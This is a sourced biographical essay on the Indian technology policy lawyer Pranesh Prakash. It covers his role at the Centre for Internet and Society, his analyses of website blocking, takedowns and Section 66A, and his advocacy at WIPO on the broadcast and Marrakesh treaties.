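# Pranesh Prakash: his career in Indian technology policy

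## Who is Pranesh Prakash, and how did he come to help found the Centre for Internet and Society?

Pranesh Prakash is an Indian lawyer and technology policy consultant. He did his best-known work, on online speech and copyright, while at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Bangalore. He joined CIS in its first year, 2008, and was a policy director there until 2018.

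Much of that work falls under access to knowledge, the policy aim of loosening copyright, patent and other limits on the use of information. CIS staff, in the Centre for Internet and Society's *December 2011 Bulletin* (2011), described it in broad terms as a campaign for justice, freedom and economic development. Tegta (2009) reported two more specific examples in *Getting the net out of its web*, written for the newspaper DNA. Nirmita Narasimhan, a colleague of Prakash, told her that Indian law required the copyright holder's permission every time someone turned a printed book into audio or electronic text for a blind reader. The second example was scientific publishing, where taxpayers fund much of the research but a few publishers control most of the output, and a subscription can use up a library's whole budget.

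India's main law on online content, including speech, is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which Parliament amended in 2008. It also covers e-commerce, computer crime, internet surveillance and the liability of intermediaries. Prakash (2009) went through the amendments in *Short note on IT Amendment Act, 2008*, during his first year at CIS.

An intermediary is a company that carries or hosts other people's content, such as an internet provider or a social network. Intermediaries matter for free speech because a government that wants a post removed can pressure the company instead of finding the person who wrote it. Advocacy groups were already complaining about this in 2012, when *Privacy, Speech at Stake in Cyberspace* (D'Monte, 2012) reported that social networks and internet companies were giving in to government pressure to monitor and block content.

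### Law school

Prakash finished school in Delhi in 2002 and went on to take a combined arts and law degree, the B.A., LL.B. (Hons.), at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. The detailed account of his student years comes from a CV he wrote around 2013. Other organisations repeat parts of it. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Pranesh Prakash* page, for instance, gives the same university and degree, but this is weak confirmation because people usually supply such biographies themselves.

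The student activity closest to his later career was the *Indian Journal of Law and Technology*, which Prakash writes that he helped found in 2004. In 2004–2005 he sat on the law school's Law and Technology Committee, which launched the journal and organised a technology law conference called Consilience, among other work. The IALS law library at the University of London lists issues from 2005 onwards in its *Indian Journal of Law and Technology* entry, which is consistent with students planning the journal in 2004 and publishing it the following year. Prakash's own account is the only evidence of how large a part he played in founding it.

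Students have kept the journal running since its founders left. Outside scholars review the articles, and anyone can read it online for free. Its editors call it the first and only Indian law journal devoted exclusively to law and technology in SCC Online's *About IJLT*. Prakash was an editor from July 2006 to June 2008.

Between January 2004 and March 2008 he also did nine placements, most of them a few weeks long. Several gave him a look at how public law works in practice:

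- In early 2004 he researched constitutional and election law, among other subjects, for Parag Tripathi, a senior advocate at the Supreme Court.
- In early 2007 he worked for another senior advocate, Rajeev Dhavan, on a long-term study of how Indian judges vote. He also did research for a submission to a parliamentary committee on a bill about inquiries into judges, and attended the hearing with Dhavan.
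- Straight afterwards he followed the Delhi advocate Trideep Pais to hearings in the consumer courts, the National Human Rights Commission, the High Court and the Supreme Court.

Prakash worked on intellectual property at two law firms. In 2005, his research at Kurian and Kurian in Chennai included international trademark registration. That September, at Lall Lahiri & Salhotra in Gurgaon, he worked on trademarks and on "passing off", the wrong of selling goods as if they were another trader's. His longest placement was at Janaagraha, a Bangalore non-profit, from October 2005 to January 2006. He was part of a team there that put together a training course on citizenship and democratic participation, and he ran the pilot for members of Janaagraha's advisory board.

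The remaining work was more ordinary and consisted of leases, an employment agreement for a software company, and a new contract between the consumer goods firm Hindustan Unilever and its distributors to replace one that was forty years old. Nothing he lists concerns online speech, and the intellectual property work he describes is about trademarks, not copyright. This suggests that he came to his later subjects through the journal and then CIS, not through legal practice.

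Prakash joined CIS straight from law school. His CV gives 2009 as the year of his degree, but he was already working at CIS in 2008, the year it opened. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Annual Report* for its first year records him presenting on software patents at a public meeting in Bangalore in late 2008, and CIS paid for him to attend an African copyright workshop in Cairo in January 2009. His last placement had ended in March 2008 and his term at the journal in June. Most likely, he had finished or nearly finished his studies when he joined, and the university conferred the degree later, but he doesn't explain the dates in his CV.

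### How CIS began

The people who set up CIS were further along in their careers than Prakash. Sunil Abraham, an engineer, had started Mahiti, which provided cheap information technology to non-profits, in 1998. He had then managed a United Nations project promoting free software across the Asia-Pacific region until 2007. Lawrence Liang was a legal theorist at the Alternative Law Forum in Bangalore. Anurag Dikshit, who had the money to fund CIS, had co-founded PartyGaming, the company behind the online poker site PartyPoker.

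Accounts differ on who had the idea for the centre. Sen (2014), in *Sunil Abraham*, a Mint profile, credits Liang, who took it to Abraham in 2008, before Dikshit provided the seed funding. Varma (2014), in The Hindu, writes that Dikshit decided to set up the centre and Abraham took on the assignment. Madhukar (2014), in *Worldwide Webmaster*, a Bangalore Mirror profile, also traces the centre to Dikshit, who wanted to put $1 million into an internet research centre in India and needed someone to build it.

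These stories are compatible if Liang was talking to both men, but they are not really independent, because all three are profiles of Abraham based on interviews with him. Tegta's account, from March 2009, is the closest in time to the events. She wrote that Dikshit, Liang, Abraham and Nishant Shah, a researcher on digital culture, created CIS together.

There is less doubt about who ran CIS. The Sunil Abraham Project, a website that documents Abraham's career, lists him as executive director from May 2008, before CIS legally existed. The state registrar in Bangalore registered it as a society on 4 July 2008, though Tegta and CIS's own annual report both give August. The first office was on the top floor of a hospital building on Cunningham Road. By the end of March 2009, the staff list had seven people: Abraham as director of advocacy, Shah as director of research, Narasimhan and Prakash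 as programme managers, and three others who handled publications and administration.

### What it set out to study, and with whose money

In a concept note from July 2008, the Centre for Internet and Society (2008) said its mission was to help realise "the democratic potential of the Internet". The Centre argued that new communication technologies tend to open things up, and that companies and governments then close them down again through law, technology and market power. It saw two American organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Harvard's Berkman Center, as resisting this, but from a largely American and European point of view. In India, it said, officials wrote internet policy with little public consultation and mostly to protect private companies. The Centre would represent citizens and consumers.

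The note takes some positions that a reader might not expect from an internet advocacy group. It argues for less policy rather than more, on the grounds that each new rule creates new offences and that the poor end up committing most of them. It is sceptical of voluntary fixes such as Creative Commons licences, with which authors permit reuse of their work in advance. It says these leave unjust law in place and may only ever serve a fringe. It also rejects openness for its own sake, arguing that communities should not have to give away traditional knowledge while intellectual property rules remain so unequal.

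Much of CIS's planned programme concerned copyright. CIS planned to propose amendments to the Indian Copyright Act and to track trade agreements that tighten intellectual property law. It would oppose American-style legal protection for digital locks, and support exceptions for disabled people, libraries and the academic sector. A summary in The Sunil Abraham Project's *Concept Note for the Centre for Internet and Society* separately lists censorship and surveillance as things to oppose outright. Three of the first board's seven members gave intellectual property reform as their area of competence. So the subjects Prakash later worked on were part of CIS's plans from the start.

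Another stated aim was to become "the default reference point" for people who make internet policy. About five years later, Prakash wrote in his CV that CIS was now widely regarded as "a default reference point" on such matters in India and abroad. He may well have believed it, but the phrase repeats CIS's own goal as an achievement and shouldn't count as an outside assessment.

The Centre for Internet and Society's list of funders by year names only one for 2008–2009, the Kusuma Trust, a charity with Dikshit as a founding trustee. The trust gave Rs 14,473,000 that year, or roughly $300,000 at the exchange rates of the time. If Madhukar's figure of $1 million is right, it presumably covered several years. Other donors contributed from 2009–2010, including the Dutch development organisation Hivos and the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani, but the Kusuma Trust remained a large donor and had given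 about Rs 91 million by 2013. The Centre published these sums after news reports suggested that its funding was the reason for its criticism of government policies.

*The Centre for Internet & Society*, a page on Kusuma Trust's website, conflicts with this account. It lists grants only from June 2010 to August 2016, totalling just over £1 million. CIS's version is safer for the early years, because CIS already thanked the trust as its donor in its first annual report, which covers the period to March 2009. The trust may be counting only later agreements.

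### Is he a co-founder?

Prakash has described his role in the founding in two ways. His CV of about 2013 calls him "part of the founding team", as does the *Pranesh Prakash* page from New America, the Washington think tank where he held a fellowship in 2019. *About me*, on his personal website, makes the bigger claim that he is "a co-founder", as does the *Pranesh Prakash* biography from LIRNEasia, the Sri Lankan think tank where he is a policy fellow.

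Prakash was not a founder in the legal sense. CIS is a registered society, and under its rules the founder members are the people who signed its memorandum of association to register it. They stay members for life and have a vote. The memorandum of the Centre for Internet and Society (2008) has seven signatories: Abraham, Liang, Shah, the researcher Achal Prabhala, the social worker Atul Ramachandra, the retired scientist Subbiah Arunachalam and the media scholar Vibodh Parthasarathi. This list comes from a transcript on the Sunil Abraham Project's website, whose editors are still proofreading it, but Abraham (2009), in *Members*, a June 2009 page on CIS's own site, lists the same seven people. Prakash was on the staff and not on the board.

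The signatures don't fully settle who founded CIS, though. Dikshit didn't sign either, and without his money CIS would not have been founded, at least not in 2008. Several people who did sign barely figure in press accounts of how it started. If a co-founder is, more loosely, anyone who helped to create the organisation, Prakash has a case. Abraham, who ran CIS, told Madhukar that it began with four employees: himself, Shah, Narasimhan and Prakash. Sen also puts Prakash in Abraham's core team. This is good evidence that Prakash was there at the beginning.

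Although Prakash was there at the beginning, none of the journalists credits him with the idea, the money or the decision to go ahead. Sen writes that Abraham started CIS. Tegta's account is the most telling, because she quoted Prakash at length in 2009 but called him a programme manager and named four other people as the organisation's creators.

So it is accurate to describe Prakash as part of the founding team, but generous to call him a co-founder. If the first employees count as co-founders, Narasimhan has the same claim as Prakash, because she was one of the same four and held the same job.

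## What did he do at the Centre, and what came of it?

Prakash was a programme manager at CIS for about four years, and he did his best-known work under that title. IBNLive still used it in August 2012, in *Haphazard censorship?*, but he was calling himself policy director in his CV by early 2013, so he was promoted between those dates. In those years he worked mainly on how the government, the courts and private complainants get material removed from the Indian internet.

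### How the government blocks a website

Section 69A of the IT Act lets the central government order an intermediary to block public access to online content. The government must think the block "necessary or expedient" for India's sovereignty, defence or security, for its relations with other countries, for public order, or to stop people inciting certain related offences. Prakash (2024) recounts in *Internet blocking and shutdowns in India and international human rights law* that ministers put this power, a late addition to the 2008 amendments, before Parliament a week before the vote, and that both houses passed it without discussion.

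Rules from 2009 set out the steps:

1. Anyone can ask a "nodal officer" for a block. If the request comes through a state government, the state's chief secretary has to approve it.
2. The nodal officer forwards it to the Designated Officer, a central government official.
3. The Designated Officer tries to find whoever posted or hosts the content and gives them at least 48 hours to respond.
4. A committee of civil servants decides whether the request fits the grounds in Section 69A and makes a written recommendation.
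5. The head of the information technology department reviews the recommendation. If he agrees, the Designated Officer issues the order.

In an emergency the government can block first and take the matter to the committee within 48 hours. If a court has ordered the block, the Designated Officer simply carries it out. An intermediary that disobeys risks a fine and up to seven years in prison for those responsible.

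### The 2011 list

In early 2011, internet users found sites blocked without explanation, including the blogging service TypePad. Prakash announced in *RTI Applications on Blocking of Websites* (2011) that CIS had sent the government two requests under the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand official records.

The Department of Information Technology replied with eleven web addresses. Krishna (2011), in *Bangalore-based NGO files RTI query asking list of websites blocked*, reported in DNA that this was the first such list to become public. The OpenNet Initiative, a project that tracked internet filtering, said the same in a short notice, *DIT's Response to RTI on Website Blocking* (2011). Both were relaying news from CIS, so they only partly confirm the claim.

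Some of the blocks were careless. One blocked address was a page of Google search results. Two others were the entire Indymedia news sites for San Francisco and Arizona. But a High Court had found only particular pages defamatory, Prakash (2015) writes in *India: visible and invisible censorship*. Another was an opinion piece by N. Vijayashankar, a Bangalore expert on internet law, about a court case between two companies. Vijayashankar learned of the block only when CIS published the list.

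Prakash posted the department's response to a second request as *Text of DIT's Response to Second RTI on Website Blocking* (2011). It showed that courts had ordered all eleven blocks, and that six officials and one politician had asked the department to block another 68 items. Firstpost reported in *Blocking online content* that 60 of these were adult sites on a single list from a Mumbai police chief. The department apparently blocked none of the 68, but it supplied committee minutes for only one, the betting site Betfair. The committee had refused to block Betfair because the state of Maharashtra gave no evidence that the site affected public order.

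In *Analysis of DIT's Response to Second RTI on Website Blocking* (2011), Prakash concluded that either the committee was not considering every request, though the rules required it to, or the department was withholding records. This may be a little unfair, because the department had told him he could inspect the files, an offer he doesn't mention.

His comparison with Google's figures is more convincing. Indian authorities had asked Google to remove more than 765 items since January 2010, yet only three of the department's 68 items were on Google services. Police and officials were mostly going straight to Google, where the safeguards of Section 69A didn't apply.

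The requests did not bring lasting transparency. In *DeitY says 143 URLs have been Blocked in 2015*, the Centre for Internet and Society reported a later reply and complained that the procedure was still opaque. In December 2017 the government refused to give SFLC.in, a digital rights group in Delhi, the list of sites blocked under Section 69A, and agreed to release only court-ordered blocks. The 2011 list had also contained only court-ordered blocks, so it did not show whether officials would disclose the blocks they had ordered themselves.

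### The leaked orders of August 2012

In August 2012, after violence in Assam, rumours of attacks on people from the north-east caused thousands to leave Bangalore. Over four days the government ordered internet providers to block pages that it thought might make things worse. Someone leaked the orders to Prakash, who published *Analysing Latest List of Blocked Sites (Communalism & Rioting Edition)* (2012) the day after the last order.

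He counted 309 items, about a third of them on Facebook and more than a quarter on YouTube. He thought the government meant well, and he would have supported a brief limit on text messages. But the list was badly compiled. It included posts that debunked the rumours, reports by mainstream news outlets, a Wikipedia page that didn't exist and fragments of HTML code that weren't web addresses. Officials blocked an entire site on the Sunday, then a single post on the same site on the Monday.

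Prakash also doubted that the blocks were legal. If the government was using Section 69A, it had to give the hosts 48 hours' notice or, in an emergency, take the first order to the committee by 20 August. He argued that it should have asked the hosts to remove the worst material instead of ordering providers to block it. According to a ministerial answer in Indian parliamentary records, the government had sent intermediaries an advisory on 17 August asking them to do this. The advisory addresses that criticism, but not his points about notice and the committee.

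Prakash lists fourteen outlets that quoted or republished the post, including Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. One of them, The Hindu, used his analysis in *Details emerge on government blockade of websites* (2012), which suggested that the government was cracking down on parody Twitter accounts. But Prakash had found no sign in the orders that officials had picked out any account just for satire.

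### Copyright blocks and the 2024 paper

Prakash returned to website blocking in his June 2024 paper, six years after his time as policy director. He writes that copyright cases account for the largest category of blocked sites in India, though Section 69A gets most of the attention. Film and music companies obtain "John Doe" orders from courts, which are issued against unknown defendants, before anyone has proved an infringement. The Copyright Act doesn't provide for blocking websites.

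He bases this on lists from internet providers that he describes as "informally collated", and he gives no figures, so it should count as an informed estimate. He had already reached the same conclusion in the 2015 chapter, from a list that the hacker collective Anonymous took from the provider Reliance Communications in 2012.

There is also good evidence that these orders block innocent sites. Rediff (2012) reported that providers had blocked all of Vimeo, a general video site, after a lawyer for two films sent them notices. The lawyer said he had asked them to block only specific pages. In 2014 the Delhi High Court ordered a block on Google Docs, but later reversed the order.

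Most of the paper compares Indian law with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that India has ratified. Under the treaty, a restriction on speech needs a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. Prakash argues that Section 69A falls short in several ways:

- Parliament took broad terms such as "public order" from the Constitution and didn't define them, which leaves officials to decide what they mean.
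- "Expedient" is a much lower bar than "necessary". The Supreme Court overlooked the word when it discussed the section in 2015.
- Blocks have no end date. Prakash had never seen an Indian order that set one, and providers still block sites that closed long ago.

He also points out a technical problem that legal writers tend to miss. Encrypted web connections prevent the internet provider from seeing which page a person is reading, so the provider can block a whole site but not a single page.

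The paper also covers internet shutdowns, in which the authorities cut off access across a whole area. Local magistrates used to order these under a general power to prevent disturbances. Since 2017 only a state or national home secretary has had the power to order them, and a committee must review each order within five days. Prakash found that magistrates kept ordering shutdowns anyway, and that states had shut down the internet to stop cheating in exams.

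His case is weak on enforcement, because Indian courts can draw on international law only where it doesn't conflict with domestic law. By his own account, the Supreme Court has already accepted a film censorship law that copied its grounds from the Constitution in the same way. His objection to the vague wording is good under the treaty but would probably fail in an Indian court.

### Takedowns and "invisible censorship"

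Prakash was more worried about the Intermediary Guidelines Rules of April 2011 than about government blocks. A block produces an order that someone can ask for or leak, while the rules could make content disappear without any public record.

Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. The 2011 rules attached conditions to that protection. Any "affected person" could complain about content, and the intermediary had to act within 36 hours or risk losing its protection. The draft rules had allowed only legally authorised bodies to complain. Prakash counted 32 grounds for removal, including "disparaging" content and content related to gambling, neither of which was generally illegal.

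In *Invisible Censorship* (2011) he described how CIS had tested the rules by sending frivolous complaints to seven intermediaries. Six took content down. None of the people whose content was removed contacted CIS, and he inferred that the companies hadn't told them. He called this censorship invisible because the rules didn't require companies to notify the user or the public, or to report removals to the government, so a right-to-information request would have turned up nothing.

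Seven companies is a small sample, and the test can't show how often people abused the rules in practice. But it does show that the incentives worked as critics feared, because a company lost very little by removing a harmless post and could end up in court for keeping a harmful one.

In the 2015 chapter, Prakash argued that the public reacts to censorship according to how visible it is, not how much speech it suppresses. His evidence is that the episodes with the heaviest press coverage were arrests, lawsuits and government demands, while takedowns got little. The argument is plausible, but it rests on his impression of the coverage rather than a count.

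In Parliament, P. Rajeeve, a member of the upper house from Kerala, moved to annul the rules. The minister responsible, Kapil Sibal, promised consultations, but Rajeeve later complained that he had heard nothing more. In the 2015 case *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court ended the duty to act on private complaints but let the government continue to require removals. New rules in 2021 brought back complaints from the public, on narrower grounds.

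### Section 66A

The same judgment struck down Section 66A, the most notorious part of the IT Act. The section carried a prison term of up to three years for sending anything "grossly offensive" or "menacing", for persistently sending false information to cause annoyance or inconvenience, and for sending certain misleading or annoying emails.

Section 66A became a national scandal in November 2012. *Section 66A and free speech in India* (Banerji, 2013) describes how police arrested Shaheen Dhada, aged 21, over a Facebook post. She had suggested that Mumbai had shut down for the politician Bal Thackeray's funeral out of fear, not respect. Police also arrested a friend who had "liked" the post.

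Prakash had called Section 66A unconstitutional in 2009. In 2012 he made the case in detail, first in a newspaper piece, *Draft nonsense*, and the next day in *Breaking Down Section 66A of the IT Act*. He traced much of the wording to a 1935 British law on abusive telephone calls and telegrams, which carried a maximum sentence of one month in prison. The Indian version applied similar wording to almost anything online and raised the maximum to three years.

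He then went through the clauses. One gave the same maximum punishment for insulting someone as for criminal intimidation, which can mean a threat to kill. Another was meant to deal with spam but mentioned neither of its defining features, that it is unsolicited and sent in bulk. India's penal code already covered the serious offences. The section had a British precedent, but a law that is valid in Britain may be unconstitutional in India, because Indian courts can strike down a law for violating free speech and British courts generally can't. Prakash wanted Parliament at least to limit the section to messages aimed at a particular person.

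He writes in his CV that two members of Parliament quoted this post. He doesn't name them, but the transcript of a debate on 14 December 2012 supports his claim. Rajeeve, who had moved a *Resolution re. need to amend Section 66A of Information Technology Act, 2000* (2012), repeated whole sentences from the post almost word for word, including an odd phrase about the "eight octagonal walls" of permitted restrictions on speech. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a member from Karnataka, used the passages on spam and on the phrase "grossly offensive". MediaNama, a technology news site, had already reprinted the post in November.

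Neither man mentioned Prakash, so "used" is more accurate than "quoted". Rajeeve also lost some of the detail. Prakash had pointed out that British courts applied one of the parallel laws to public Twitter posts, but Rajeeve's resolution stated that this law covered only messages between two people. Prakash had also warned that the section might accidentally affect people who send email under a different address, but Rajeeve told the house that doing so was now a crime.

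The speeches didn't persuade the government. Sibal had said that morning that the law needed no amendment. Another member, Shantaram Naik, argued that police misuse was no reason to remove a law and that the courts could define its terms. After the public outcry, as Index on Censorship noted, Sibal issued guidance to the states on using the section. It required police to get a senior officer's approval but, as Rajeeve objected, left the section's wording unchanged.

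The Supreme Court struck down Section 66A in March 2015, according to PRS Legislative Research's *A background to Section 66A of the IT Act, 2000*. The petitioner, Shreya Singhal, a young woman from Delhi, had argued that the section was too vague to apply objectively. Prakash had been right about the law, but so had many others. According to the introduction to his post, lawyers widely considered the section unconstitutional. His clearest contribution was to the debate in Parliament, which did not change the law.

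### Copyright reform

Prakash had more mixed results with copyright. He wrote a civil society submission on the government's amendment bill in 2010, and Parliament passed the final version in May 2012. It included an exception CIS had wanted from the start, which lets people convert books into formats that disabled readers can use. It also included legal protection for digital locks, which CIS had opposed, though this protection was milder than in American law.

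A takedown clause particularly alarmed Prakash. In December 2011 he warned that it would let anyone get material removed by claiming copyright in it, without proof and with no penalty for lying. He predicted the death of the internet "as we know it". The clause Parliament passed was less drastic. A host has to cut off access for 21 days, but can then restore it unless the complainant has obtained a court order. False complaints could still do harm, but the prediction was overblown.

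His most public fight was over parallel importation, which means bringing genuine copies bought abroad into India without permission from whoever holds the rights there. An early version of the bill would have allowed it. Supporters expected cheaper books and more choice, especially for students and libraries. Publishers objected that they paid for exclusive rights to sell a title in India and that surplus foreign copies would undercut their editions.

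Prakash defended the proposal in an August 2011 blog post, which he said "kicked off a lot of controversy amongst publishers". The following month he spoke on copyright at a publishing conference in Goa. The organiser, Publishing Next, introduced him as someone who believed that existing copyright law could not serve the publishing industry well, particularly for e-books. Parliament passed the bill without the clause, as the publishers wanted.

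### Privacy, encryption and Aadhaar

Prakash writes in his CV that the government appointed him to the Group of Experts on Privacy, led by A.P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, but he doesn't describe what he contributed. In October 2012 the group proposed nine privacy principles and a system of privacy commissioners. India had no general data protection law until 2023.

Another privacy dispute ended much faster. In September 2015 the government published a draft encryption policy that would have required users of messaging apps and social media to keep unencrypted copies of their messages for 90 days in case the police wanted them. It withdrew the draft within days, amid heavy criticism and just before Prime Minister Narendra Modi was due to visit Silicon Valley. In a post in LIRNEasia's *Pranesh Prakash Archives*, one of its writers credited "informed and articulate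 experts such as Pranesh Prakash" with warning the government. The praise came from outside the Centre, but he was one of many critics, and the timing of Modi's trip probably mattered too.

Prakash was also critical of Aadhaar, the national identity number that the government links to people's fingerprints and iris scans. The Centre for Internet and Society lists two critical pieces among his posts on its site. One, from September 2016, accuses the agency that runs Aadhaar of "glaring errors" in answering a critic. The title of the other, from April 2017, describes the scheme as a shift from "We the People" to "We the Government". Staff sometimes posted other people's work on the site, so he may have posted these pieces without writing them.

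## Which international roles and fellowships did he hold?

While campaigning in India, Prakash also represented CIS abroad, most often at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright, patents and trademarks. He was elected to a post in the body that coordinates internet domain names, and he held three fellowships connected with American institutions. The host organizations' records confirm most of this, but they also show that his CV gives the wrong year for two meetings.

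### The World Intellectual Property Organization

WIPO's member states discuss new copyright treaties in its Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights, which meets in Geneva. When a draft is far enough along, the committee can recommend that WIPO's General Assembly call a diplomatic conference, where governments settle the final text. Advocacy groups and industry bodies attend the committee as observers, who can make statements and lobby delegates but can't vote.

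In its *Statement of the Centre for Internet & Society*, dated 16 December 2009, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) thanked WIPO for accrediting it as an observer. Prakash drafted another statement, on broadcasting, for the same WIPO session, and his colleague Nirmita Narasimhan read it out. He delivered several later statements himself.

Prakash's CV dates the committee's 23rd session to late 2012, but WIPO's *Report* (2012) shows that it ran from 21 November to 2 December 2011, and lists him as a participant for CIS. He makes the same mistake with a meeting of WIPO's enforcement committee, which Prakash (2011), in *CIS Intervention on Future Work of the WIPO Advisory Committee on Enforcement*, dated to 30 November and 1 December 2011. These look like typing errors, since he correctly dates the 24th session to July 2012, as does WIPO's *Draft Report* (2012), which lists him again.

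### The broadcast treaty

WIPO members have been discussing new protection for broadcasters since 1998, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *2011 WIPO General Assembly, selections from report SCCR report, on broadcast treaty* (2011). Supporters want a treaty against signal piracy, which means retransmitting a broadcast without permission. Many developing countries shared this aim. In July 2012 Iran, speaking for the Asian Group, told WIPO's copyright committee that broadcasters needed a new treaty.

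CIS feared that broadcasters would get a new layer of exclusive rights on top of copyright. In 2007 the General Assembly had told the committee to take a "signal-based" approach, which protects the transmission and not the programme it carries. Prakash (2012), in *CIS's Statement at SCCR 24 on the WIPO Broadcast Treaty*, argued that the latest draft did not follow this instruction, because it covered recordings and gave 20 years of protection to a signal that lasts for milliseconds.

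He also asked why broadcasters needed extra rights. They invest in infrastructure, in licences for other people's work, and sometimes in work of their own. He said an existing treaty, the Rome Convention, already protects the investment in infrastructure, and copyright protects the other two. He argued that internet transmission needs so little infrastructure that it should get no new protection, even when a traditional broadcaster does it. At the previous session, he had said that the proposal would give large broadcasters rights online that small webcasters wouldn't have (Prakash, 2011, *Statement of CIS on the WIPO Broadcast Treaty at the 23rd SCCR*).

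The objection about the 20-year term is hard to answer, because a term that long only makes sense for a recording. The argument about infrastructure is weaker, because he gave no figures in either statement and streaming live video to millions of people is expensive.

These statements had little visible effect. In *Comments to the Ministry on WIPO Broadcast Treaty (March 2011)*, which CIS sent to the Indian government, Prakash (2011) asked India to "continue to oppose" rights for webcasters, so India already opposed them. He supported India's amendments that November. The treaty was still a draft at the committee's 43rd session, where Shweta Mohandas spoke against it for CIS.

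### The Marrakesh Treaty

CIS had more success with a treaty for people who are blind or have another disability that prevents them from reading ordinary print. Prakash (2026), in *India's moment to restore balance to copyright*, gives the example of Narasimhan, who is blind. She could not legally buy a book from the United States in DAISY, a digital format for disabled readers, though Prakash could buy any printed book or e-book he liked. Some countries let charities make accessible copies without the copyright holder's permission, but these national exceptions did not normally allow the charities to send copies abroad.

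The Marrakesh Treaty deals with both the copying and the border. WIPO's *Summary of the Marrakesh Treaty to Facilitate Access to Published Works* sets out the main rules:

- Every member country must have a copyright exception that allows accessible copies of published works. Non-profit organisations can make and distribute them without asking the copyright holder.
- An organisation in one member country can send its copies to a similar organisation, or directly to a disabled reader, in another.
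- The organisation must have lawful access to the original and change only what is needed to make it accessible. It must also check that the people it serves qualify.
- A country may limit its own exception to works that disabled readers can't buy on reasonable terms.

With these rules in both countries, an American library for the blind can send a DAISY book to a reader like Narasimhan. The treaty doesn't require publishers to produce or sell accessible editions.

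Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty for the visually impaired in 2009, but Intellectual Property Watch, a news service that covered WIPO, reported that the draft had "unravelled" by the end of the 2011 session. In July 2012, Prakash told the committee that the way some states had stalled the work was "a matter of shame". In the Centre for Internet and Society's *CIS's Statement at SCCR 24 on the Treaty for the Visually Impaired* (2012), he offered India's new copyright exception as a simpler model and asked for a diplomatic conference. CIS also endorsed statements by six other organisations. Knowledge Ecology International's *SCCR24 points to a pathway for a diplomatic conference for VIPs* (2012) records that the session ended with a plan for an extraordinary General Assembly in December, a step towards that conference.

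Prakash gave his angriest speech at a special session in April 2013. In the full text, which he shortened for the meeting, he accused the European Union, the United States and a few others of "slowly bleeding this treaty to death" with bureaucracy. Their delegates worried that sighted people would abuse the exception. He replied that copying by sighted people would remain illegal whatever the treaty said, and that anyone who wanted to pirate a book already had a scanner and the internet. Extra checks, he argued, would do little to stop piracy but would make life harder for blind readers.

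His argument was good, but it only partly succeeded. The "commercial availability" condition he had singled out remained as an option for each country's domestic exception. He still called the result "reasonably workable" when he spoke for CIS at the end of the Marrakesh conference. Delegates adopted the treaty on 27 June 2013, and it came into force on 30 September 2016, after twenty ratifications or accessions.

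Prakash thought the treaty mattered beyond disability. International copyright law mostly guarantees rights to copyright holders and lets countries decide whether to make exceptions, but in this treaty governments agreed to make an exception compulsory. Prakash (2013), in *CIS's Closing Statement at Marrakesh on the Treaty for the Blind*, presented this as recognition that copyright can be a barrier to knowledge and that states sometimes have to limit it.

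Governments negotiated the text of the WIPO treaty for the blind, while Prakash criticised drafts and lobbied as an observer. For example, he had published an analysis by CIS and another advocacy group, the Third World Network, of a 2011 draft. Srivastava (2014) overstates his role in *Pranesh Prakash: Influencing India's IP Laws*, a Forbes India profile, by writing that he had worked with WIPO "to draft a treaty for the blind".

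In Marrakesh, Prakash said that his blind colleagues had led much of CIS's work on the treaty, and he thanked the World Blind Union and Knowledge Ecology International for reviving the issue. He also paid tribute to Rahul Cherian, a disabled Indian lawyer and CIS fellow who had worked on the treaty for years but died before its adoption.

### Internet governance

Prakash's other international work concerned who should make the rules for the internet. He favoured multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part.

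The Internet Governance Forum is the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. It doesn't make binding decisions, and civil society groups can organise sessions and speak alongside officials. Prakash lists the 2008 meeting in Hyderabad as his first. In 2009 he organised a panel in Egypt on open standards, which are published technical formats that anyone can build on. In 2010 he organised two workshops on the subject in Lithuania.

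He spoke on four panels at the 2012 Internet Governance Forum in Baku, including one on companies' growing role in censorship. The Forum's profile of him as a civil society participant confirms his involvement but not the individual sessions. CIS separately lists him as a speaker at a 2013 session on human rights and free expression.

Just before the Baku meeting, civil society groups held their own gathering, called Best Bits, to agree on a common position. It had no formal power over policy. Prakash writes in his CV that he "helped lead the drafting" of its statement, but no outside source confirms this.

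His elected post was at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its Non-Commercial Users Constituency (NCUC) represents non-profits and individual users in policy-making on generic endings such as .com and .org. In December 2013, NCUC members elected Prakash to the executive committee as the representative for Asia and the Pacific. He received 62 votes, against 43 for the runner-up, according to the chair's announcement to members, *2013 NCUC Election Results* (Drake, 2013). Four candidates stood for the seat, while most of the other seats had only one.

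The work was mainly administrative. NCUC's *Elections 2026* describes the committee's duties as management, outreach and contact with ICANN's staff, taking a few hours a week. Prakash's first suggestion, in his reply to the election results, was to find out why 84 members hadn't voted. He expected "a very interesting and productive year". A 2015 conference biography still lists him on the committee, so he probably served more than one term.

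### The argument over the United Nations

In 2012 governments were arguing about whether the UN should have more control over the internet. India had proposed a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policy, with governments as members and other groups as advisers. Governments were also due to meet in Dubai that December to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Prakash wrote about the Indian proposal in the Times of India in June and about the treaty talks in the Asian Age in December.

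Governments that wanted a stronger UN role had a serious case. ICANN worked under a contract with the US government, which gave the US a position no other country had. They argued that public policy is a job for states, and that the UN at least gives poor countries a formal seat. They could also cite the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN agreement that assigned separate roles to governments, companies and civil society. Critics worried that governments would use new powers to censor or monitor people.

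India tried again at the ITU in 2014 by proposing a resolution on making the information society more secure. Kovacs (2015), in *Re-Interpreting Document 98*, accepted that human rights activists found parts of it hard to support, but still thought the proposal deserved attention. The conference did not pass it.

In an April 2012 article for the Indian Express, *Practise What You Preach*, Prakash called for multistakeholder policymaking within India. That November, he argued in Mint that the same approach could fix the IT Act's procedural flaws and free speech problems. At Marrakesh, he praised WIPO for letting civil society into the talks and contrasted this with trade agreements such as the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

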